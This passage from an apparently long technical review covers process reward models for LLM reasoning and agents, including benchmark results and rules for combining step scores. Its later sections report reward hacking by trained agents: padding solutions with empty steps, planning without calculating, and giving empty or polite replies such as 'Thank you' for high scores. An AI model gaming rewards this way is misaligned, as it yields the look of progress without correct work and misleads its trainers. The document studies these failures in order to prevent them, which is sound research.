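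The chance of success depends on which model finishes the work. "3 × 2 = 5" has a value of about 0.375 for the model in the example, but the value would be close to 1 for a model that always checks its multiplication, even though the step is just as wrong. A coach that estimates the chance of success can therefore go out of date as the agent improves, even if the agent keeps writing the same steps.

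The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts published coaches by what they estimate. Models trained on PRM800K estimate correctness, and AutoPSV infers it from changes in a verifier's confidence. VisualPRM and Math-Shepherd estimate the chance of success, and Zhang and colleagues followed Math-Shepherd's method. StepWiser scores how much a chunk of reasoning changes the success rate. BiRM and DuaShepherd have two outputs, one for correctness and one for the chance of success.

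The survey lists Zhang and colleagues' own coaches, the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, among the models that estimate value, but Zhang and colleagues say a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. The models' training labels are closer to measuring correctness. A step passes if at least one of eight continuations succeeds and a language model finds no error in the step, so a correct step that usually leads to failure can still pass.

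How to combine a coach's scores depends on what they measure. Suppose a coach gives the four steps of a solution 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, multiplying them is reasonable and gives 0.216. If each is the chance of success from that point, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, so the solution has a 90% chance of success. When Zhang and colleagues used coaches to choose among solutions, the last score worked best for coaches trained on continuations, and the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human labels or verdicts.

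### Coaches for agents that use tools

An agent's individual actions are often hard to call correct or incorrect, so a coach can estimate the chance of success instead. Choudhury (2025) built AgentPRM on this idea in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* and tested it in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet.

The agent plays each task many times. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, the system collects the set $G(s,a)$ of attempts in which the agent took that action in that situation, and averages what followed:

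$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{G(s,a)}\ \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

Here $t$ is the turn of the action and $T$ is the number of turns in the attempt. The reward $r_k$ is usually zero until the end, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring $\gamma$, if the agent opened the fridge in the same situation in four attempts and three of them succeeded, the label is 0.75. The coach learns to predict these labels, the agent trains on the coach's scores, and the cycle repeats with the improved agent.

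This works well when situations repeat. ALFWorld has short commands and a limited set of objects, so many attempts pass through the same situation. In open-ended work, the agent may never be in exactly the same situation twice. Each label then comes from a single attempt, and every action in that attempt gets the same label, apart from the discount, based on whether the attempt succeeded. This brings back the credit assignment problem the coach was supposed to solve.

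Choudhury's agent, based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, completed 64.9% of unfamiliar tasks after learning from demonstrations. Three rounds of AgentPRM raised this to 88.1%. An agent from the third round reached 91.0% when it proposed 16 actions at each turn and the coach picked one. GPT-4o completed 65.7% with the same prompt and no training on the game. The main comparison includes no agent trained by reinforcement learning on task success alone, so it is unclear how much the scores for single actions contributed to the gain.

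*Android Coach* (Gan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of estimate for agents that operate a phone. Its PRM judges whether a single tap or swipe is correct. To make the PRM's training labels, the researchers asked the agent's model what it would do at each step of a successful demonstration and marked the action correct if it matched the demonstration. A different action counted as wrong even if it would have worked just as well. A second model, which they call the coach, learns to predict an action's return from the PRM's scores and the final result.

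The second model lets the agent learn from several possible actions on one screen without carrying them all out. The trained agent's success rate was 7.5 points higher than the untrained agent's on the AndroidLab benchmark and 8.3 points higher on AndroidWorld. When Gan and colleagues trained the same agent with two standard methods, GRPO (the group comparison that DeepSeek used) gained 2.9 and 5.4 points, and PPO (an older algorithm) gained 3.1 and 4.6. Their own method also learned from more actions per screen than either of these, so its larger gains can't all be attributed to the PRM.

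In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of scores for single tool calls. They wanted to stop outcome rewards from penalising good tool calls in failed attempts, such as a sensible search followed by a wrong answer.

To train their coach, Ma and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 read whole attempts and judge whether each tool call was necessary and whether the agent used the tool properly. A call is labelled 1 only if it passes both tests, so a well-written but unnecessary search gets a 0. They found that 10,000 labelled attempts and a coach with 3 billion parameters were enough. A 7-billion-parameter coach did no better on the same data, perhaps because it overfitted.

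They then compared agents trained on final answers alone with agents that also received the coach's scores. With GRPO, the coach's scores raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 42.3% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter agent and from 46.9% to 48.6% for a 7-billion-parameter agent. With PPO, the gains were about 2 points. These gains are much smaller than AgentPRM's 23 points, but the baseline is much stronger because it already includes reinforcement learning on final answers.

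A model's written criticism might be more useful than its score. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-RRM, a model that reads a whole attempt and produces an analysis, a critique and one score between 0 and 1. It learned from examples labelled by the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Because it scores the whole attempt rather than each action, it is closer to a judge than to a coach.

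Fan and colleagues used the coach's output in two ways. One agent received a reward for a correct answer plus 0.3 times the coach's score. Another also read the coach's critique of its first attempt, tried again, and learned from both attempts. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need tools, an agent trained on correct answers alone got 34.0%. The agent that also got the score reached 36.9%, and the one that got both the score and the critique reached 43.7%. On WebWalkerQA, which tests web browsing, the results were 43.5%, 45.3% and 46.2%. The agents did not see critiques during these tests.

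The GAIA percentages seem to come from 103 questions, so adding the score alone gained three correct answers, which could easily be chance. Adding the critique as well raised the gain to ten. The agent with critiques also made twice as many attempts per question during training, so extra practice may explain some of its lead. Even so, the result suggests that MAPPA loses useful information when it reduces each critique to a number.

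### Accuracy in mathematics

The ProcessBench results from Zhang and colleagues also allow a comparison between learned coaches and prompted general models. The table shows the average F1 over the benchmark's four parts, and the two percentages used to calculate F1 for Omni-MATH, the hardest part.

| Model | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
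| o1-mini (prompted) | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (learned) | 64.8% | 78.8% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (learned) | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (prompted) | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (prompted) | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (learned) | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |

These scores date from January 2025, and general models have improved a lot since then, so a prompted coach built today should do much better. The table is still useful for comparing methods. A small learned coach with clean labels beat a general model ten times its size, but o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, beat every learned coach. Liu and colleagues likewise find that a model's skill as a prompted scorer is closely related to its reasoning ability.

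A coach's most common mistake is to miss an error. On Omni-MATH, every model in the table accepted correct solutions more often than it located the first error in flawed ones. This is bad for training because the agent then usually gets a good score for a wrong step.

Coaches have particular trouble with solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located the error in 13.9% of them, a coach trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 58.1%. An outcome reward is also wrong for these solutions, so a coach could add the most here.

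Some coaches seem to base their scores mainly on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues checked which step of each solution got the lowest score. For four public coaches, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The score for a whole solution depends heavily on its lowest-scoring step, so these coaches often work more like outcome reward models.

### Accuracy on agents' actions

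Neither ProcessBench nor PRMBench, another step-level benchmark for reasoning, covers tool use. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does, with 984 decisions collected from four benchmarks for tool-using agents. Each decision comes with the history so far, descriptions of the tools and two possible actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The model has to pick the correct action, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

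They found the wrong actions in two ways. For some decisions, they followed a known good solution partway, asked an agent for the next action, and kept that action as the wrong one if it differed from the solution's. For others, they let an agent attempt the whole task, and if it failed, a language model identified the first mistake and wrote a correction. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. People agreed with the verified labels in 96 of 100 sampled cases.

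| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO (learned) | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (prompted) | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 (prompted) | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompted) | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Math-Shepherd (learned) | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
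| Qwen3-4B (prompted) | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |

Coaches trained on mathematics had accuracy close to chance. ToolPRM-GRPO, a version of Qwen3-4B trained on other decisions from BFCL and ToolSandbox, had the best average. Reinforcement learning made a big difference. Versions that only imitated labels averaged 57.1% and 63.2%, and they were much less accurate on the two benchmarks they hadn't trained on.

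ToolPRM-GRPO, the learned coach, leads overall only because of its BFCL score. On the other three benchmarks it averages 76.0%, compared with 84% to 85% for the three large prompted models, which include Gemini 2.5 Flash, the coach for the mathematics agents in MAPPA. A developer with labelled decisions from the environment where the coach will be used can therefore train a small coach that does better there than a large general model, but a strong general model is the safer choice elsewhere.

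On BFCL, all three large models did worse than guessing, which suggests that something systematically misled them. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to copy files into a folder. The wrong action calls the copy command with full file paths, which would work on an ordinary computer. In this environment, the command only accepts files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. The wrong action looks more direct to anyone who overlooks this restriction. The benchmark's wrong actions include choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong arguments and replying in text.

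The low scores are also hard to reconcile with how Li and colleagues checked the labels. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 voted on the labels, and each should find a decision easy if all the voters agreed on it. The models may have had different information or instructions when they voted. The voters may also have disagreed on many BFCL decisions that were included anyway, since people reviewed some of the split votes. Until this is clear, the BFCL column is weak evidence about prompted coaches.

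Choosing between two actions is also easier than what a coach usually has to do during training, which is to score one action at a time and keep its scores comparable. A model could choose correctly between every pair shown together and still give a mediocre action an 8 in one call and a good one a 6 in the next.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A more accurate coach isn't necessarily more useful. Zhang and colleagues compared coaches trained on different labels. The one trained on human labels had the best F1 on ProcessBench but came third at choosing the best of eight solutions. The one trained on their own continuation labels was best at choosing, despite coming third on ProcessBench. The exact order means little, because the best-of-8 results differ by less than two points and none of the four coaches beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). It is more informative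 that a 16-point lead in F1 didn't lead to better choices.

In the same paper, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model for whole solutions, has an F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench, half that of the PRM of the same size. Yet the solutions it chose were correct 68.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the PRM. A chosen solution only needs the right final answer to count as correct, so a coach that correctly penalises faulty reasoning behind a right answer may even score lower on this test.

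For tool use, Li and colleagues found a closer connection between a coach's accuracy and how much it helps the agent. On GTA and BFCL, coaches that scored higher on ToolPRMBench also brought larger gains when choosing among eight candidates, and those below 50% often made the agent worse. The coaches ranged from near guessing to strong, so the benchmark can at least help identify ones to avoid. It is less certain that a few extra points would help among good coaches. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that a coach's accuracy may not match its performance in selection, search or reinforcement learning.

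A coach is only useful in training if it can distinguish between the actions that this particular agent produces. Suppose an agent proposes five next steps for a proof. All five are correct, but only one helps to complete the proof. A coach that judges correctness perfectly gives each step a 1, so no step has an advantage and the agent learns nothing from the comparison. A less accurate coach that estimates the chance of success might give the steps 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and the agent would learn to prefer the useful one.

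The order could be reversed for another agent. If that agent often makes mistakes and then corrects them, a coach that estimates the chance of success may score the mistakes highly, while a coach that judges correctness would penalise them. Each coach's benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

A coach's scores become less accurate as the agent changes. To limit this, Choudhury keeps each new version of the agent close to the previous one, whose attempts the coach learned from. Even so, with one coach, trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate eventually fell from 82% to 70% while the coach's scores kept rising. Choudhury also trained several coaches on different parts of the data, hoping disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together.

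## How scores become changes to the agent

Even if a coach ranks every step correctly, training on its scores can make the agent worse. The training algorithm combines the scores into a return for each action, and what the agent learns depends largely on how they are combined.

### From scores to advantages

If an attempt has $n$ actions and the coach gives action $i$ the score $r_i$, the standard return of action $t$ is

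$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the return is the plain sum of all scores from action $t$ onwards, and at 0 it is the action's own score. The advantage is the return minus a reference level, called the baseline:

$$A_t = G_t - b.$$

The baseline may be the average return of other attempts at the same problem, the average over a whole batch of problems, or a value model's prediction. Training then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

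$$\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action and $s_t$ is everything that came before it. An action with twice the advantage gets twice the push.

Adding up scores comes from older uses of reinforcement learning, such as games, where the aim is to collect as many points as possible. A coach's scores are different because ten correct steps aren't worth ten times as much as one if the problem needed only one.

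### What a sum rewards

Suppose an agent solves the face mask problem in three correct lines, and the coach gives each line 0.9. In another attempt, the agent writes the same three lines and then restates the answer three times. The coach gives each restatement 0.8. These scores are sensible because the restatements are true but less useful than the working.

With $\gamma = 1$, the first action's return is $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$ in the short attempt and $2.7 + 3 \times 0.8 = 5.1$ in the padded one. If the baseline is the average of the two, 3.9, the first action's advantage is −1.2 in the short attempt and +1.2 in the padded one. Training therefore favours the padded solution, although the coach scored every restatement below every line of working. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 2.4 and 4.0, so discounting reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

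*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a sum also lets good steps make up for a bad one. Five steps at 0.9 and one serious mistake at 0.1 add up to 4.6, compared with 2.7 for the short, correct solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that agents may learn to write "safe" steps that raise the total without making the answer more likely to be right.

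The zero point of the coach's scale also affects which behaviour is rewarded, because summing the scores rewards extra steps when they are positive and stopping early when they are negative. If the developer subtracts 1 from every score, the coach's ranking of steps stays the same, but the short attempt now totals −0.3 and the padded one −0.9. The short attempt beats the padded one, but an attempt with no steps totals 0 and beats both.

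### Rewarding only progress

This problem long predates language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

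Klassen's simplified version shows why. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back now earn $2 - 1 = 1$ point, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move away, the same two moves lose 2 points, so the agent no longer benefits from repeating them.

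Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds a reward for moving from $s$ to the next situation $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The extra reward pays for an increase in potential and charges for a decrease. When the training algorithm adds up these rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. With $\gamma = 1$,

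$$\sum_{i=t}^{n}\left[\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

If the final situation has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_t)$ remains. This term depends only on the agent's situation before it acts, so it is the same for every available action and can't change which one is best. This guarantees that the same behaviours are optimal with and without the extra reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse behaviour optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

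A coach's score for the solution so far can serve as the potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based rewards with direct reward shaping, which gives the agent the potential itself as a reward at every step. Adding up a coach's scores amounts to direct reward shaping. Klassen's slides suggest that a good potential approximates the value of a situation under the best behaviour. Coaches that estimate the chance of success fit this description better than coaches that judge whether a step is correct.

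The guarantee also limits what the coach can teach. If the main reward is for a correct final answer, a poor coach could slow learning down, but no coach, however good, could change which behaviour is best. A nonsensical solution that happens to reach 12 masks would still be worth as much as a sound one. Potential-based shaping also can't replace an answer key, because without any outcome reward the shaping terms cancel and the agent has nothing to optimise.

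A developer who wants the coach's scores to affect an attempt's total reward can use plain differences and keep the last potential. Each step then earns its own score minus the previous step's score, and the attempt's total reward is its last score. The short solution earns 0.9 and the padded one 0.8, so padding reduces the reward. If the last restatement scored 0.95, padding would add 0.05, but a hundred more restatements at the same score would add nothing.

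### An agent that learned to pad

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that summing step scores can go badly wrong in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a reward for each correct answer plus the sum of a learned coach's step scores. The coach was trained on hard labels, based on eight continuations per step.

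The untrained model answered 24.9% of the MATH test problems correctly. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When Gao and colleagues added the coach's scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training problems. The agent's solutions had become much longer and had far more steps.

In one example, the agent had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", with no working, and the coach scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Many more steps followed, some containing only a word or an emoji. The return was 146.42, whereas a correct answer added 5 in the main experiments.

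The coach was wrong to give empty headings high scores, but it correctly gave the last steps low scores, including only 0.13 for "Step nothing". Because the scores were summed, the agent still earned 0.13 more by adding that step than by stopping.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem by padding a correct solution. Adding meaningless steps at the end, or repeating a step from the middle, raised the return far above that of the original. They also tried two simple remedies, penalizing each step and dividing each score by the number of steps. With either remedy, the padded solution still earned a higher return than the original if it repeated the final answer enough times. Dividing by the number of steps turns the sum into an average, and enough copies of a high-scoring sentence will raise an average.

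Their own remedies limit how much the coach's scores can add. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.85, each good line in the mask example gets 0 and each restatement gets −0.05, so padding lowers the return by 0.15. With a threshold of 0.7, every line gets 0 and padding has no effect. No extra step can raise the return. However, Clip gives an empty attempt the best possible total from the coach, so it has to be used with the reward for correct answers.

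*Delta* uses differences, but subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one. In an attempt with $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1,\\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

Adding these up from step $k$ leaves only $r_k$, because the later scores cancel. Each step's return is its own score plus the reward for a correct answer, except for the last step, which gets only the answer reward. Later coach scores no longer affect the returns of earlier steps, which partly restores the protection that Uesato and colleagues wanted from process rewards.

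Subtracting in this direction loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The coach's score for each step stays in that step's return, so the agent can learn things from the coach that the answer reward doesn't teach, including the coach's mistakes.

Using Clip and Delta together prevented the collapse, but the coach still added little to a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on MATH reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for answer rewards alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models sampled their answers at random, adding the coach improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points for all six. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the differences were smaller, and one model got slightly worse.

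### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

When researchers use a coach to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step, but when they train an agent, they add the scores up. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this mismatch with PURE, a method that uses the lowest score for training too.

If $w$ is the worst step, the return of step $t$ is

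$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get 0. In the mask example, the short attempt is worth 0.9 and the padded one 0.8. The return stays within the range of a single score, however many steps the agent writes.

To avoid rewriting the training software, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by reweighting the scores before adding them up:

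$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i.$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights going to the lowest scores. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step and the sum approaches the minimum. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1, which worked better than 0.01 or 1. At this temperature, the mask solution is worth 0.90 without padding and 0.83 with it.

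These totals show which attempt is worth more overall, but the agent decides whether to pad at the end of the third line, so the third action's return also matters. The table gives both returns for the same scores, leaving out any reward for the answer. Clip uses a threshold of 0.85. If steps tie for the minimum, the last one counts as the worst.

| Rule | First action, short | First action, padded | Third action, short | Third action, padded |
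|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 5.10 | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| Score minus previous score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Clip | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Minimum, softmax form | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Only the sum gives the padded attempt a higher total reward, but Delta and the softmax form also give the third action a higher return when the agent goes on to pad. An action's return normally leaves out rewards from earlier steps, because the action can't affect them. Under these two rules, though, an earlier step's reward depends on what the agent writes later. For example, padding lowers the reweighted scores of earlier steps, but the restatements' returns don't include that loss.

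This calculation uses an invented example, and the loophole may matter less in real training. Delta kept Gao and colleagues' training stable, and combining it with Clip closes the loophole in this example because the good lines then earn 0. Cheng and colleagues' coach also gives wrong steps negative scores, so the softmax form still penalises adding a wrong step.

### What happened when the rule changed

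Cheng and colleagues trained their coach on the human labels in PRM800K. It was good by the standards of early 2025, with an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, about a point above the human-label coach that Zhang and colleagues tested. Cheng and colleagues used their coach to train three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight attempts at each.

When the coach's scores were summed, training of the agent based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the agent's average over five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the same coach and the softmax form of the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%.

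One solution from training shows how the sum and the minimum rule differ. The problem is to find a complex number after a rotation. The agent's first three steps set out an approach, and the next six carry it out, with a mistake midway. Under the sum, training made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect working less likely, so the agent was learning to plan without solving. Under the minimum rule, training made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

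Unlike MAPPA's experiments, these include agents trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Base model | Untrained | Correct answers only | Coach only, minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

The two rewards did about equally well. The coach-only agents reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in roughly 30% of the training steps, without using the answers to the training problems. This is some of the best evidence that scores for single steps can speed up learning. But the coach depended on a large set of human labels, and each step of training required running it.

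The differences in final accuracy are too small to show which reward is better. Two of the five benchmarks are short competition exams, and one problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best saved checkpoint, which favours runs that do well briefly and then get worse.

In every run that relied on the coach alone, Cheng and colleagues saw the coach's reward rise while the share of correct answers fell sharply. This happened at around step 270 in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, so the minimum rule had delayed reward hacking from step 25 but hadn't prevented it. The researchers got their best average, 53.3%, from a run in which they also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems.

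### Three ways to exploit the coach

The agents found different exploits, depending on the rule for returns, the baseline and the coach itself.

**Thinking without solving** came from adding up the coach's scores, which widened the gap between planning steps and the lower-scoring calculation steps. In one example, the agent had to calculate a sum of three trigonometric terms. It wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use and how to combine the results, but never substituted any numbers. Each step was a reasonable suggestion, and none could contain a calculation error because the agent didn't calculate anything.

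The baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried led the agent to give one-step answers. They subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts from the reward for each step, so longer solutions had more subtracted. Suppose a three-step solution and a one-step solution each receive 0.9 in total, and the average step reward is 0.3. The three-step solution ends up with $0.9 - 3 \times 0.3 = 0$, and the one-step solution with $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$.

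The training software started a new step at each blank line, so the agent stopped leaving blank lines. In one case, it had to find a median of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It wrote a long solution as a single block, which the coach could give only one score, and got $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues replaced the baseline, which depended on the number of steps, with one that didn't.

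The coach's scoring led the agent to give empty answers. The agent replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing at all, and the coach gave it a high score. The coach scores each step using only the problem and the text so far, so the score can't reflect that nothing will follow, and a polite sentence isn't a mathematical error. The minimum rule probably strengthens the incentive to give empty answers, because every real step is another chance of a low score.

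Empty answers were the most common form of hacking in the coach-only runs, and all of those runs eventually ended this way. Cheng and colleagues call this outcome inevitable with this type of coach. They suggest adding some checks of the final answer, or using a coach that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Neither suggestion changes how the scores are combined. Switching between the sum and the minimum would not help, because a reply of "Thank you" with a high score is high on both.

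In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the coach's scores and also checked some final answers. At step 361, the agent began to repeat itself at length in some solutions with correct answers. The answer check accepted these solutions, the coach hadn't learned to penalise repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers attribute the collapse to these solutions. The loophole in the softmax form may also have contributed, but they didn't test this. When they gave no reward for solutions that repeated the same text, the agent repeated itself in different words.

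### MAPPA's rule and the number of turns

MAPPA, the method with a prompted coach, uses a plain sum. Li and colleagues take the coach's score, on its scale from 0 to 1, and subtract a small penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{coach}} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta = 0.01.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's choices have moved from it. The return of an action is the sum of these rewards from that action to the end of the same agent's turns, with no discount. The training system then compares it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns of all agents in the batch:

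$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} r_i, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \frac{G_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

DeepSeek's method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same prompt instead. Li and colleagues rejected it because agents later in a pipeline don't receive the same prompt in each attempt. The Code Executor may get a correct draft from the Problem Solver in one attempt at a problem, and a draft with a false assumption in another. If the Code Executor does better in the first attempt, the better draft may be the reason.

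Freezing the earlier agents' output would make the comparison fair, but every agent would then need its own set of attempts, and the agents couldn't adapt to one another during training. Li and colleagues also expect an average over the whole batch to be less sensitive to noise in the coach's scores. However, this average makes an action's advantage depend partly on how the coach scores unrelated problems and other agents.

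The sum could also reward extra turns. The Code Executor in the mathematics experiment can take up to five turns, each with its own non-negative score. Suppose it finishes one attempt in a single excellent turn scored 0.9, and another in three mediocre turns scored 0.6 each. If the batch has a mean return of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the drift penalty is negligible, the advantages are as follows.

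| Turn | Score | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single excellent turn | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| First of three mediocre turns | 0.6 | 1.8 | +1.6 |
| Second of three mediocre turns | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| Third of three mediocre turns | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Training would make the excellent turn less likely and the first mediocre one much more likely. Comparing returns across the batch doesn't solve this, because the training system subtracts the mean after adding up the scores, so an agent with three turns has still collected three scores. But the limit of five turns keeps the problem small, since no return can exceed 5.

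This is an inference from the formulas, not a result Li and colleagues report. The Problem Solver and the Verifier seem to act only once per attempt in the mathematics experiment, so the sum can't reward them for extra turns. A coach could also offset the effect by scoring unnecessary turns close to 0, but the mathematics prompt contains no instruction to look for them.

It is unclear from the training records whether the agents padded their work. The coach gives one score per turn, however long the turn is, so only extra turns can add to the sum, not extra text within a turn. The Qwen3-4B agents' shorter responses therefore don't rule out padding.

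The Code Executor may have called tools more often because it had learned to check its work with code, or because running code gave it a reason to take another turn and collect another score. Tool use hardly changed with the smaller model, so any reward for extra turns was not strong enough to change every agent's behaviour.

Li and colleagues don't report how many turns the Code Executor took over the course of training, so it's unclear whether the number rose. They could test whether the sum was responsible by training the agents again with $\gamma = 0$, so that each turn's return is just its own score.

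## Whether scores follow correctness or its appearance

In MAPPA's appendix, Li and colleagues include two evaluations in which the coach gave good scores to incorrect mathematics. Both are of the Problem Solver, whose drafts the coach scored without access to the true answer.

### Good scores for flawed drafts

In one problem, the agent had to count the rectangles inscribed in a regular 12-sided polygon. It noticed that the diagonals of such a rectangle are diameters of the surrounding circle, but then assumed that the two diameters must be perpendicular, which is true only of squares. The problem included code for a drawing of an example rectangle, and the agent used it to work out that the diagonals weren't perpendicular. It dropped the assumption, but it also stopped using diameters, switched to a method based on perpendicular sides, and got stuck.

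The coach gave this draft 0.8. Under the heading "Excellent Self-Correction", it called the check "a sign of a very strong reasoning process".

The other problem was about colouring the 12 line segments of a two-by-two grid. The agent planned to go through every colouring of the 4 inner segments and count the ways to colour the 8 outer ones. It got the wrong answer because it treated the left and right halves of the grid as independent, although squares on either side share a segment. The coach called this "a very strong attempt" and gave it 0.6.

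These scores could be fair credit for good partial work. The Problem Solver's job is to give the later agents something to build on, and the coach is prompted to judge how helpful its output is, not whether it is correct. If every rectangle's corners must be corners of the dodecagon, the observation about diameters nearly solves the problem, because any two of the six diameters make a rectangle, which gives an answer of 15.

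The coach could also be rewarding the style of the reasoning. A draft that only stated the fact about diameters would have helped the later agents just as much, but it would have contained no self-correction for the coach to praise. In the grid problem, a well-organised plan based on a false premise could do more harm than a messy one, because the Code Executor might rely on it and compute the wrong thing.

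The coach may also have misjudged the mathematics in the dodecagon draft. Li and colleagues don't print the problem's wording, but if the rectangles' corners can lie inside the dodecagon, counting pairs of diameters would miss some of the rectangles, and the method the coach criticised as too complex may have been the better one.

### Telling fair credit from payment for style

Editing a draft and scoring it again can separate these explanations. If an edit changes the wording and keeps the logic, the score should stay the same. If it changes the logic and keeps the wording, the score should fall. The quantity to watch is

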